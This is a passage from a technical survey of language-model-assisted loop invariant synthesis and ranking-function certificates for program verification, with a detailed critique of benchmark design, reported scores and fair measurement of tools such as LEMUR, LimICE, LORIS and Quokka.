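For programs that make random choices, a ranking function need only fall on average. Suppose a loop runs while n > 0 and changes n by −1 with probability 2/3 and by +1 with probability 1/3. The expected value of n falls by 1/3 per pass, which proves that the loop stops with probability 1. Abate describes this kind of certificate, called a ranking supermartingale, and related certificates that bound the probability that a program stops.

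Neural model checking (2024) extended neural ranking functions to temporal properties of hardware, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Hardware is supposed to run forever, so termination is the wrong goal. The method instead builds a small automaton that follows the system and marks certain states, so that a run violates the property exactly when the automaton can mark states in that run infinitely often. The certificate is a function that is bounded below, never increases, and decreases by at least a fixed amount at every marked state. Marked states can therefore occur only finitely often, so no run violates the property.

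One example is an n-bit counter c that repeatedly counts down to 0 and jumps back to 2ⁿ − 1, and that must reach 0 infinitely often. A run violates this requirement if c is never 0 after some moment. The automaton guesses this moment, marks every later state, and abandons the guess if c reaches 0. The ranking function f is 2ⁿ before the guess and c after it. It stays constant while the automaton waits, falls when the automaton makes the guess, and falls by 1 on every step after that. This short function covers all 2ⁿ values of the counter, and a solver can check it by considering a single step.

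## Language models that propose loop invariants

A general-purpose language model can read a program and write an invariant for it without special training, but its answers are often false or too weak. How a system handles these wrong answers greatly affects how many problems it can solve. Fan and colleagues tested 367 problems in linear arithmetic, allowing 600 seconds for each. They obtained 195 proofs when they asked DeepSeek V3.2 only for complete invariants, and 349 when they used the same model in their own system, LimICE.

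### Deleting the conditions that fail

A model usually answers with several conditions joined by "and", so one false condition makes the whole answer false. Houdini can remove the false conditions, and *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) names Loopy as a system that filters a model's candidates this way. Filtering can also combine two wrong answers into a correct one. For the running program, "x ≥ 3 and x is odd" and "x mod 7 = 3 and x < 100" are both false, but if Houdini filters all four conditions together, the two that remain prove that x never equals 700.

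*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) uses a similar filter for Dafny, a programming language whose verifier turns programs and their invariants into queries for Z3. When a proof fails, DafnyPro removes the conditions that are not inductive and tries again. If the proof still fails, it restores them before the model's next attempt, since one of them may be essential and only need a correction. It also rejects any answer that changes the program. In one example, a model replaced `b := a + 1` with `b := a`.

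With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to ten attempts per program, DafnyPro verified 86% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench. The filter contributed about 3 percentage points on DafnyBench and about 12 on HumanEval-Dafny. A list of eight general hints helped more on both collections. Dafny sometimes fails to complete a proof even though the invariant is sufficient, for example because the program doesn't state that an array equals its slice from the first element to the last.

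### Turning a guess into the next goal

LEMUR keeps a useful guess even if the verifier cannot prove it yet. Consider a program with three variables that all start at 1. Each step simultaneously replaces x with x + 1, y with y + x, and z with z + y, and z ≥ 1 must always hold. The proof could go like this:

1. The model proposes y ≥ 0. If the verifier assumes this, it can prove z ≥ 1.
2. The verifier cannot prove y ≥ 0 by induction, because y would fall if x were negative. So y ≥ 0 becomes the new goal.
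3. The model proposes x ≥ 0. This is inductive, and it implies that y ≥ 0 is preserved.

If the model had instead proposed y = 1, z ≥ 1 would have followed just as easily. But y is 2 after one step, so the new goal would be false, and LEMUR would have to backtrack and try another guess. As in *Quokka*'s rules, a guess counts towards the proof only once the verifier has proved it.

Bharti and colleagues report that LEMUR with GPT-4 solved 107 of the 133 Code2Inv problems, using an average of 4.7 proposals and 33 seconds. With GPT-3.5 it solved 103, using an average of 8.6 proposals and 36 seconds. They give no time limit for these runs.

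### Recombining fragments

A model may produce every part of an invariant but never combine them correctly. LaM4Inv collects parts from several answers and discards those that fail bounded model checking, which examines every run up to a fixed number of passes through the loop. In the running example, one pass is enough to discard "x is odd", but "x < 700" is kept under any limit below 100 passes. A solver must therefore still check the combined formula against the usual obligations.

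Clause2Inv prompts the model only for literals, which are simple conditions without "and" or "or", and a search program joins them. For the earlier program with j, k and t, the model would only have to list t = 0, t ≠ 0, k = 0 and j = 2k + 2. The search would then have to find "t = 0 and k = 0, or t ≠ 0 and j = 2k + 2", using counterexamples to rule out wrong combinations.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* reports that, on the same 316 programs, LaM4Inv solved 309 and Clause2Inv solved 312. It does not give the models or time limits behind these figures. Later reruns with other models and programs had lower success rates.

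The weakness of this approach is that literals can be combined in so many ways. In one of Fan and colleagues' problems, the model and the program text together supplied 91 literals. Joining two at a time with "or" gives 4,095 pairs, and an invariant may need several of these pairs at once.

### Adding one lemma at a time

LimICE makes the search smaller by looking for one part of the invariant at a time. It builds a sequence of lemmas ψ₁, …, ψₙ such that

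- Init ⇒ ψⱼ for every j
- ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψⱼ₋₁ ∧ ψⱼ ∧ Tr ⇒ ψⱼ′ for every j
- ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ ⇒ P

where ψⱼ′ is ψⱼ after the step. The second condition is relative inductiveness, an idea that Fan and colleagues take from IC3. A lemma may rely on the earlier ones, so it need not be inductive alone. If all the lemmas hold before a step, all of them hold after it, so their conjunction is an ordinary inductive invariant.

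In the earlier program, x and y start at 1, each step replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x, and y ≥ 1 must hold. Suppose the verifier has returned the bad state (−1, 0) and the pair (−1, 1) → (0, 0), which shows that y ≥ 1 is not inductive on its own. LimICE can first accept x ≥ 0, which is inductive and excludes the bad state. It then deletes both counterexamples, which cannot restrict the next lemma because any conjunction containing x ≥ 0 already excludes (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). With the pair gone, y ≥ 1 fits the data and is inductive relative to x ≥ 0.

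LimICE never deletes a positive example, because every lemma must include the starting states. A new lemma has to exclude only one of the remaining bad states, whereas a complete invariant must exclude them all. If two conditions depend on each other, LimICE can join them into a single lemma.

LimICE first collects literals from the program text, such as the property and the branch conditions, and then prompts the model for more. If the model only repeats earlier answers, LimICE gives it the lemmas found so far and prompts it to explain why they do not prove the property and to propose literals that fill the gap. When the search finds no further candidate, an ICE decision-tree learner runs on the remaining counterexamples for up to 30 rounds, after which LimICE prompts the model again.

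With DeepSeek V3.2 and a limit of 600 seconds per problem, LimICE solved 47 of 50 non-linear problems and the 349 linear ones, averaging 8.8 and 15.2 seconds per solved problem, respectively.

Fan and colleagues also tested the search separately. They recorded ten rounds of literals from DeepSeek, repeated this five times, and gave the same lists to LimICE's search and to Clause2Inv's. On average, LimICE's search solved 309 linear and 46 non-linear problems, while Clause2Inv's solved 298 and 36. Since both searches used the same literals, the difference must come from how each search combined them.

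With Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and at most 50 iterations, LimICE still solved 326 linear problems and 32 non-linear ones. The decision-tree learner directly solved 39 of the 326. It is unclear how much the small model contributed to the others, because Fan and colleagues did not test LimICE without a model while keeping the tree learner and the conditions from the program text.

One of their worked examples also contains a mismatch between the program and its proof. The program is

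```
x := 0,  y := 10,  z := 0
repeat any number of times:
    if x = y then z := 0 else z := z + 1
    x := (x + 1) % 10,  y := (y − 1) % 10
z ≤ 5 must hold at the end
```

LimICE's proof includes the lemma y ≥ 0, which holds if % never gives a negative result, as with the remainder operation in SMT solvers. But Fan and colleagues present the program in C, where (−1) % 10 is −1. In the C program, y becomes negative on the 11th pass and z reaches 6 on the 17th. The program therefore violates its assertion, although the lemmas are valid for the formulas the solver checked.

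### Returning the faulty step

A counterexample shows that an invariant fails, but not why the model expected it to work. LORIS asks the model for its reasoning and checks that instead. In one example, a starts at 0 and changes by +1 or −1 on each pass, while j counts from 1 to a positive number m. The program must end with −m ≤ a ≤ m. The model proposes

- −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1
- j ≥ 1
- m > 0

All three are true, but they do not imply the property, because nothing limits how large j can be when the loop ends. LORIS proceeds as follows:

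1. Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, reports which obligation failed.
2. The model writes a step-by-step proof of that obligation in ordinary language. Here it claims that j = m + 1 when the loop ends.
3. A separate session with the model translates each step into a logical implication. The claim becomes "j > m implies j = m + 1".
4. Z3 finds that this implication is false, and LORIS tells the model which step failed and why.

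The model then adds j ≤ m + 1, and the proof succeeds. When LORIS's developers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it instead replaced the first one with −m ≤ a ≤ m, which is true but not inductive.

The translation does not have to be reliable, because Frama-C still checks every invariant. A bad translation can only mislead the model and waste an attempt. In a manual check of ten runs with GPT-4.1, 90 of 108 translated steps were faithful to the original.

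The evaluation used 460 single-loop C programs, with limits of 600 seconds and 150,000 tokens per run. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. The second figure better estimates what a user would get from one run. On 50 non-linear programs, LORIS solved 45 in at least one run with GPT-4.1, 47 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 47 with o4-mini.

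Of the 445 programs solved with GPT-4.1, 140 had no correct first answer in any of the five runs and were solved only after feedback. Each round of feedback also gave the model another attempt, so the figures don't show how many of these programs it would have solved with five or ten more fresh attempts without feedback.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* also describes cases where LORIS fails. One involves a program with the same structure as the one with j, k and t. The model proposed "j = 2k + 2 or k = 0", which is true but not inductive because it omits the condition on t. After feedback, the model sometimes deleted the invariant instead of adding the condition, and sometimes weakened the invariant to "j − 2k − 2 is divisible by 4", which is inductive but cannot prove the property. In another case, the model failed to notice that one branch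 of the program could never run, and checking single steps does little to correct such a misunderstanding of the whole program.

### Reasoning models with Z3

Models trained to reason at length before answering may need less help. Bharti and colleagues combined three of OpenAI's with Z3 in a simple loop. If Z3 refutes a proposal, the next prompt contains the counterexample. They allowed five proposals per problem and five seconds per solver query, and reported these results on the 133 Code2Inv problems:

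| Model | Solved | Average proposals | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 133 | 1.00 | 55.5 s |
| o1-mini | 133 | 1.04 | 14.5 s |
| o3-mini | 133 | 1.37 | 25.9 s |

The earlier doubts about this result, the nine false properties and the faulty query in the paper, remain. One of the paper's own examples adds to them. After a counterexample, the model proposed

i ≥ 1 and sn = i − 1 and i ≤ size + 1

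and Bharti and colleagues say that Z3 confirmed it. The first and last conditions together imply size ≥ 0. The formula can therefore pass initiation only if the program guarantees that size is not negative, and the paper does not mention such a guarantee. In the counterexample that prompted the change, size was −2.

### Generating compared with repairing

Most of these systems assume that a model can use information about its mistakes. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, measured generation and repair separately. They took 210 problems at random from 429 for which earlier work had found at least one valid invariant. For generation, they sampled up to 50 answers from GPT-4o and counted a problem as solved if any of them was valid:

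| Prompt | 10 samples | 30 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19% | 32% | 40% |
| With instructions | 27% | 41% | 49% |
| With two solved examples | 61% | 72% | 76% |
| With both | 57% | 73% | 78% |

The highest rate, 78%, excludes the 53% of prompts that exceeded the model's length limit, so the 76% rate is more useful. The 76% also needs careful interpretation, because the solved examples came from similar problems in the same collection and could match the new problem very closely. In the pair that Akhond and colleagues print, the two programs have the same starting states and steps, and the solved one has a stronger property. Any valid invariant for the solved example is therefore also valid for the new problem, and the model could copy it.

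To test repair, Akhond and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first two wrong invariants for each problem, 420 in total. It repaired 6% of them when given only the obligation that had failed, and 16% when also given the values that violated it. Some of these repairs only removed a stray word that had caused a syntax error.

GPT-4o's rates for generating invariants (78%) and repairing them (16%) are not directly comparable, because the first is the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts and the second is the share of wrong invariants that the model fixed. It would be fairer to compare the repair rate with the success rate of a single fresh sample. Ten samples solved 61% of problems in the setting with solved examples, so one sample must succeed at least 6% of the time on average, but the true rate could be much higher. A repair might therefore be more or less likely to succeed than a fresh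 attempt. Still, GPT-4o usually failed to fix an invariant even when it had a counterexample, which fits with what Pirzada and colleagues found when they added counterexamples to VerIbmc's prompts.

Akhond and colleagues also tried to divide the task by obligation. They asked the model for formulas that passed initiation, consecution and safety separately, then asked it to combine them. This solved at most 8% of problems. The task is hard because a single formula must pass all three obligations. Passing them separately is easy, since "true" passes initiation and consecution for every program, and "false" passes consecution and safety. Formulas that pass one obligation each may therefore have nothing in common with a formula that passes all three. LEMUR and LimICE avoid this problem because each of their parts must itself hold throughout every run.

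### Training models to propose better invariants

A simple use of training is to decide which candidates to check first. In 2023, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a ranking model to distinguish valid invariants from invalid ones. If one of 50 candidates is valid and the order is random, a verifier needs an average of 25.5 checks to find it. With a ranking model that always places it among the first five, the verifier needs at most five. Ranking mistakes slow the search but don't change which candidates the verifier accepts.

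Other researchers train the proposer. Verifiers find many correct invariants that could serve as training examples, but these can be hard to learn from. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a loop where x starts at 0 and y at 100, and each pass adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y while y is positive. The verifier UAutomizer produced a 603-character invariant with 21 cases joined by "or", though 5x + 3y = 300 is a much shorter invariant.

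The Wonda method first removes redundant parts from the verifier's output, such as n ≤ n and unnecessary type conversions. A language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, then proposes four simpler versions of each long invariant. These may differ in meaning from the original, so the verifier checks again that each is correct and sufficient to prove the property. This process produced 7,284 training and validation examples.

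Pinto and colleagues evaluated the trained models on 362 problems from InvBench, a collection of C programs. Of these, 123 were hard, meaning that UAutomizer alone needed more than 15 seconds. Each model made one proposal per problem, and the rates are averages over three runs. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, they were:

| Training data | Correct, hard problems | Faster proof, hard problems | Correct, easy problems |
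|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 11.1% | 42.3% |
| Raw verifier output | 29.3% | 13.6% | 26.9% |
| With redundant parts removed | 33.1% | 12.7% | 34.5% |
| Full Wonda data | 44.4% | 24.7% | 50.8% |

The raw invariants made the model worse on easy problems, while the rewritten ones improved it on both sets. "Correct" means only that the invariant holds in every run, so even a formula as weak as x > 0 would count as correct for the running program. The rate of faster proofs is more informative because it counts only invariants that settle the problem sooner than UAutomizer could without them.

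Pinto and colleagues also report that their 14B model matched GPT-5.2 in total time, averaging 162.9 seconds per hard problem compared with 163.4. However, GPT-5.2 gave a correct invariant more often, for 72.4% of hard problems compared with 43.4% for the 14B model. Their times are close partly because UAutomizer also works on the original problem in parallel, which limits the time lost to a bad proposal. UAutomizer alone averaged 193 seconds. GPT-5.2's average also includes about 8 seconds for producing its answers.

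Training a model to repair invariants requires wrong invariants paired with corrections. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, create these pairs by damaging correct invariants. Their software starts with a verified Dafny program and makes one or more changes to an invariant, such as deleting a condition or replacing < with ≤. If Dafny then rejects the program, the software combines the damaged invariant, the error message and the original invariant into a training example. Each verified program can yield many examples.

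On 472 DafnyBench programs, training raised the zero-shot rate of the small models Gemma-4-E4B from 8.1% to 50.8% and Qwen3.5-4B from 9.3% to 53.6%. The training data included examples with the invariant removed as well as examples with it damaged, so these gains do not show that the models learned to repair invariants. The better evidence is that adding the damaged invariants improved results under repeated refinement, which are reported separately.

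Banerjee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-14B on attempts by larger models. Compared with training only on correct solutions, adding explanations of errors slightly lowered the success rate on the first attempt but raised it over five attempts. By using one of the two resulting models for three attempts and the other for two, they verified 69.5% of 197 held-out DafnyBench programs.

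King and Koutavas give reproducibility as another reason to train small models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in 2026, so nobody can reproduce the early results that used it. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model and rerun it later.

### Larger programs under human supervision

Most of these test programs are short, and many have a single loop. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on 37 published algorithms, mainly from graph theory, with nested loops and changing data structures. A person approves the specification, the software locks it, and the person supervises the proof.

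Before attempting a proof, their system tests each candidate invariant on random runs of a Python version of the algorithm. It applies three tests, which the running program can illustrate:

- The truth test looks for a reachable state that violates the candidate. A run of 100 passes refutes x < 700.
- The induction test takes a state from a real run, changes it slightly, and checks whether one step breaks the candidate. If it changes 696 to 693, the next step refutes x ≠ 700.
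- The drop test removes one condition and checks whether the rest still seem inductive. In "x ≥ 3 and x mod 7 = 3", the first condition is unnecessary.

Such tests take little compute and need no solver. They can miss errors, but Dafny still checks the final proof. Wesselink and colleagues verified difficult algorithms, including the Hopcroft–Tarjan test for whether a graph is triconnected, and many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days of interactive work. A person could change the strategy or suggest proof ideas, so the results do not measure the success rate of the models alone.

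## Measuring invariant proposers fairly

Published success rates for invariant proposers range from below 10% to 100%. The models differ, but so does the meaning of success. Researchers may ask whether a candidate

- matches a reference invariant;
- is inductive;
- proves the goal;
- proves the goal sooner than the verifier would alone.

*Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (Kexin Pei and colleagues, 2023), the earliest evaluation of language models on this task, used matching. Its reference invariants came from Daikon, a tool that runs a program, records its variables and reports conditions that held throughout the recorded runs. Wei and colleagues object that these conditions may be false in other runs, and that matching can reject a correct formula written differently, such as a ≥ 1 instead of a > 0. Matching also doesn't test whether the formula is strong enough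 to prove anything.

Suppose such a tool records the first 50 passes of the running program and reports x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 353. Four candidates would then score as follows:

| Candidate | Matches the reference | Inductive | Proves x ≠ 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 353 | yes | no | no |
| x ≥ 3 | yes | yes | no |
| x > 2 | only if the comparison recognises equivalent formulas | yes | no |
| x mod 7 = 3 | no | yes | yes |

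The false candidate matches and the only useful one does not, so matching measures none of the other three things.

A proposed invariant must also save the verifier time. A verifier might take longer to check the list of a hundred exclusions than to find its own proof, even though the list is inductive and proves the goal. The candidate x ≠ 700 is true and implies the goal, but the verifier would have to solve the original task to confirm it.

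### What Quokka measured

Wei and colleagues designed *Quokka* to measure the saving. They took 866 programs with loops from SV-COMP, a yearly software verification competition, and used UAutomizer as the baseline because it can find invariants without help. Each of nine models proposed one invariant per program. *Quokka* ran two queries in parallel, one to confirm the invariant and one to prove the goal from it. The measured time includes the time the model took to answer, which averaged between 0.3 and 8.1 seconds.

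| Model | Correct invariants | Solved in 60 s | Of these, beyond the baseline | Solved in 500 s | Of these, beyond the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 321 | 5 | 342 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 402 | 5 | 417 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 466 | 13 | 487 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 474 | 11 | 500 | 0 |
| o3 | 550 | 534 | 17 | 549 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 591 | 16 | 620 | 1 |
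| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 659 | 17 | 689 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 661 | 15 | 694 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 681 | 21 | 710 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 gave a correct invariant for 82% of the programs, but only 2.4% were programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone in 60 seconds. With a 500-second limit, there was almost nothing left to gain. This is partly because Wei and colleagues chose to focus on problems that UAutomizer can solve within the time budget. The last column is therefore weak evidence about whether models help with programs that UAutomizer cannot solve.

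The "solved" columns are easy to misread. Wei and colleagues do not report the total for the baseline, UAutomizer alone, but their other results give a lower bound. When the prompt included two solved examples, GPT-5.2 solved 730 programs in 60 seconds, including 20 that the baseline did not solve, so the baseline must have solved at least 710. Without examples, GPT-5.2 solved 681 programs, 660 of which the baseline also solved. It therefore gained 21 programs over the baseline and lost at least 50.

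A proposer that always answered "x == x" would do better on this count. The verifier would confirm the invariant at once, and the other query would be the original problem, so the proposer would solve about as many programs as UAutomizer does, at least 710. Users can avoid the losses by also running the verifier on the original problem, as Pinto and colleagues did. The model then contributes the 21 extra programs and any time saved on the others.

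The average solving times have a similar defect. The published average for Llama-3.1-8B at the 500-second limit is 309.9 seconds. But the model solved 321 programs within 60 seconds and only 21 more after that, so its average over solved programs cannot exceed 87 seconds. The published average must include the unsolved programs, apparently counted as 500 seconds each, so it mostly reflects how many programs the model failed to solve.

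In a summary of the work for the ICLR conference, Wei and colleagues report the more informative result that *Quokka* made verification at least 1.2 times as fast on 81 of the 866 programs, compared with 39 for the best earlier system.

The number of correct invariants is a poor guide to such gains. With GPT-5.2, Wei and colleagues obtained 639 correct invariants when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, 710 with the plain prompt and 764 with two examples. The number of programs gained at 60 seconds hardly changed, at 18, 21 and 20 respectively.

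### What a time-out means

*Quokka* also does not directly test whether a candidate is inductive. It inserts the candidate into the program as an assertion, which the verifier can prove by any method it has. The time limit is 1.2 times what UAutomizer needed for the original problem, so a good invariant can count as a failure if the verifier does not prove it in time.

In one program c, x and y all start at zero, and each pass adds 1 to c, then 1 to y, then y⁵ to x. The model proposed c = y. Initiation is 0 = 0, and consecution says that if c = y, then c + 1 = y + 1. UAutomizer nevertheless timed out. (Proving c = y would not have settled the program's assertion, an equation of degree six in y, but the candidate was true and inductive.)

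In another program, the assertion was y² − 2x + y = 0, and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. Wei and colleagues read 50 time-outs by hand and found five recurring categories, one of which was restatements like this. A time-out is expected in such cases because the model has not made the problem any easier.

Their wider breakdown of GPT-5.2's failures lists 56 refuted invariants and 490 time-outs. The total of 546 doesn't match the 156 programs the model left unsolved at 500 seconds, so the breakdown must come from a different limit or run. It suggests that false invariants were a smaller problem than time-outs, but the exact proportions are unreliable.

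### The first version and its opposite conclusion

The first version of this work appeared in September 2025 under the name InvBench, with 226 programs, and concluded that model-based verifiers did not yet offer a significant advantage over conventional ones. Half of the programs were easy, meaning that UAutomizer solved them within 30 seconds. On these LEMUR solved 55 of 113, while Loopy and LaM4Inv solved none. On the 113 hard programs the numbers solved were:

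| System | 10 s | 100 s | 300 s | 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loopy | 0 | 2 | 18 | 50 |
| LEMUR | 32 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 73 | 95 | 113 |

The choice of programs determined UAutomizer's scores at both 10 and 600 seconds. Any program that it solved within 10 seconds was in the easy half, so LEMUR's lead of 32 to 0 at that point is less impressive than it looks. At 600 seconds UAutomizer had solved every program in the set, so no rival could beat it. LaM4Inv's zeros probably reflect its software more than its method. It had solved 299 of the 316 programs in its own collection, but Wei and colleagues found that it failed on outside programs, perhaps because it needed preprocessing steps that its developers had not documented.

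The later version expanded the set from 226 programs to 866 and added newer models to the test. InvBench mainly compared earlier systems with UAutomizer, whereas the later paper presents *Quokka* as a system of its own and emphasises that it beats the earlier ones.

New models cannot explain all of the difference, because some models appear in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave correct invariants for 15.0% of the easy programs and 13.3% of the hard ones in InvBench, but for 72% of the programs in the later set. o3 rose from 39.8% on the easy programs to 64% on the later set, where Sonnet 4 now scores higher than o3. Changes in the programs, the prompt or the rule for counting an invariant as correct must account for much of the difference. The two versions' results against UAutomizer are closer than their conclusions suggest, since a gain of at most 21 programs at 60 seconds and one at 500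 seconds is still small.

Wei and colleagues reran earlier systems with one common model, GPT-5.2, so a better model can't explain *Quokka*'s lead. *Quokka* solved 353 programs that LEMUR did not, and 129 of these had several loops. Wei and colleagues suggest that LEMUR searches too many combinations of program locations and candidate invariants in such programs, while *Quokka* has the model pick only one. They also found crashes in LEMUR's logs, so part of the lead may come from more reliable software.

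### Sets that favour one side

Wei and colleagues also ran UAutomizer on the collections that earlier systems had used. Their results at two time limits were:

| Collection | Programs | Its own system, 10 s | Its own system, 600 s | UAutomizer, 10 s | UAutomizer, 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 316 | 144 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Loopy | 469 | 0 | 403 | 372 | 413 |
| LEMUR | 47 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

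On the first two collections, a verifier without a language model did at least as well and was usually much faster. The earlier papers had omitted this comparison. But LaM4Inv solved 13 programs that UAutomizer missed, and Loopy solved 40. Together with UAutomizer, LaM4Inv would have solved 312 programs and Loopy 453.

UAutomizer scores zero on LEMUR's 47 programs because LEMUR's developers selected programs that UAutomizer could not solve in 600 seconds. To see whether LEMUR's advantage extended further, Wei and colleagues picked another 50 such programs at random, and LEMUR solved 12 of them within 600 seconds. This is the best evidence here that a model can help a verifier solve programs it otherwise couldn't, not just work faster. The evidence would be stronger if they had also run a different conventional verifier on the 50 programs, since it might solve some of them without a language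 model.

The choice of problems can also favour the models. Akhond and colleagues sampled only from problems with a known valid invariant, which were 429 of the 940 in the collection. GPT-4o's 76% success rate is therefore not an estimate for an ordinary problem. If it solved none of the other 511, its rate over the whole collection would be about 35%. It would presumably solve some, so the true rate lies between the two.

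### Equal hardware

With one candidate, *Quokka* runs two verifier queries in parallel, while the baseline runs one. With N candidates, *Quokka* runs 2N, so choosing the best of eight takes 16 parallel queries. At a 60-second limit, these can use up to 960 seconds of verifier time in total.

A single 500-second run of UAutomizer solved at least 20 of the 21 extra programs that were solved within 60 seconds with GPT-5.2. The results therefore show that a model can reduce waiting time, but not that it saves computation. Wei and colleagues report no baseline with equal hardware. Sixteen identical copies of UAutomizer would add little, but a user with 16 processors could run it with different settings or alongside other verifiers such as ESBMC. If such a mix solved the same 21 programs in 60 seconds, the model would have contributed nothing on this measure.

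Picking the fastest of several runs can also produce an apparent speed-up by chance. Suppose that none of eight invariants helps, and that running times vary independently and uniformly by up to 20% either way. The fastest run will take about 84% of the usual time on average, an apparent speed-up of 1.18. In InvBench, going from one sample to 16 raised o3's average speed-up on the easy programs from 1.09 to 1.12, a rise small enough that this effect alone could explain it. The share of programs with a correct invariant rose from 39.8% to 50.4%, which is harder to explain by chance variation in timing.

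### The verifier, the budget and the run

The same model can get very different scores with different verifiers. When Wei and colleagues replaced UAutomizer with ESBMC, the number of GPT-5.2's invariants that the verifier confirmed fell from 710 to 455. But the number of programs gained at 60 seconds rose from 21 to 30, perhaps because a weaker baseline leaves more to gain.

Papers that use the same benchmark can set different checking tasks, which complicates comparisons between them. *Lemur* (2023) reports that ESBMC alone solved 68 of the 133 Code2Inv problems in ten minutes, and that its system, LEMUR, solved 107 with GPT-4. Bharti and colleagues compare their own result of 133 with LEMUR's 107, but they checked candidates with Z3 on ready-made logical formulas, whereas LEMUR had to verify C programs. The difference of 26 problems therefore reflects both newer models and an easier checking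 task.

Time limits and numbers of attempts also vary. Code2Inv had an hour per problem when it was compared with LEMUR, which had ten minutes. LEMUR averaged 4.7 proposals per problem, but one problem took 90.

Published scores vary even for one system on one well-known set of problems. Code2Inv's totals on its own problems include 106, 92, 90 and 73. Ryan and colleagues obtained the 90, and suggest that it differs from the 92 because of the test machine or the network's random starting weights. The 73 comes from *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the AutoSpec system.

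Random variation matters most when the claimed improvement is small. In *Quokka*, further training raised Qwen2.5-7B's number of correct invariants from 419 to 431. That could mean 12 gains and no losses, which would be convincing, or 56 gains and 44 losses. If training had no effect and 100 programs changed by chance, the difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of 10, so a difference of 12 would be unremarkable. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the totals.

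### Short and familiar programs

Most test programs are short. The average is 18 lines in LaM4Inv's collection, 20 in LEMUR's, 25 in Loopy's and 52 in *Quokka*'s. Developers also often filter out programs with harder features. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023), the paper behind Loopy, began with 1,166 programs, removed those with arrays or pointers, and focused on the 555 that had exactly one loop and one function.

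Success on such programs may not carry over to programs with more than one loop. *InvWeaver* (2026) tested several systems on 82 programs of this kind. Code2Inv solved 10, CLN2INV 15, its gated successor 16, and AutoSpec, which uses a language model, at most 40, while the paper's own system solved 72. The first three are older systems designed for single loops, and *InvWeaver* had to extend them, so the comparison is somewhat unfavourable to them.

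The collections also overlap. Loopy's collection contains all the Code2Inv problems, and *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* built its set of 460 programs by merging several earlier collections and removing duplicates. Good results on three of these sets are therefore not independent confirmations.

Contamination is a related problem, because a model's training data may include a test program or its invariant. Wei and colleagues kept the SV-COMP programs that they used to generate training data separate from their test set. This guards against contamination during fine-tuning, but SV-COMP is public, so the models' original training data may already have included the test programs.

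Contamination doesn't invalidate an accepted proof, but it makes the success rate a poor predictor of success on new programs. One can test for it by changing a program's constants. If the running program started at 4, added 9 and had to avoid 900, the answer would be x mod 9 = 4. If a model returned the memorised x mod 7 = 3, that invariant would fail initiation. The original program is now useless for testing new models, since the *Quokka* paper prints it together with its invariant.

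### 124 problems or 133?

The Code2Inv set contains 133 C programs with matching files for a solver. Ryan and colleagues removed nine because each can violate its own property on some permitted input, so CLN2INV solved all 124 that remained. Later papers nevertheless report scores of 133.

A missing assumption is enough to make a problem impossible. Consider

```
i := 0,  n := any integer
while i < n:   i := i + 1
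i = n must hold at the end
```

The property is false when n is −1, because the loop never runs and i ends at 0. If the solver file adds the assumption n ≥ 0, the property is true and i ≤ n proves it. Two papers can therefore use nominally the same program and report different answers about whether it has an invariant.

This kind of difference explains LimICE's score. Fan and colleagues corrected errors in the problems before testing, so their score of 133 is for a corrected set. Laurent and Platzer (2022), in *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, count 132 problems and report that a tree search with no learned guidance solved all of them in seconds. Their set can omit at most one of Ryan and colleagues' nine problems, so either at least eight of the nine were true in the version they used, or their checker accepted false claims. A difference in the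 encoding seems much more likely than a faulty checker.

Bharti and colleagues' score of 133 remains unexplained. They used Code2Inv's solver files, which may contain assumptions that the C programs lack. If the nine properties are still false in those files, the check must be broken, because no correct score could exceed 124. A broken check is a real possibility, since the query printed in the paper is faulty.

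So 124 and 133 can both be perfect scores, but on different sets of problems. Some later papers have confused them. *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models* lists CLN2INV as solving 124 of 133, as if it had failed on nine. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) repeats the claim of 100% without mentioning the invalid programs. The denominator also changes the other systems' percentages. LEMUR's 107 is 80% of 133 but 86% of 124.

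Loopy's developers handled false properties better. They used the original sources, UAutomizer and manual inspection to label the properties as true in 469 of their 555 single-loop programs and false in the other 86.

### A reporting protocol

These problems suggest the following rules for a fair test:

1. Publish the exact program and solver files, and state whether integers are unlimited or wrap round. Label each property as true or false, and keep some false ones as controls. A sound system must prove none of them.
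2. Choose the programs without looking at the results of any tool in the comparison. If one tool's results did decide the choice, say so beside its score.
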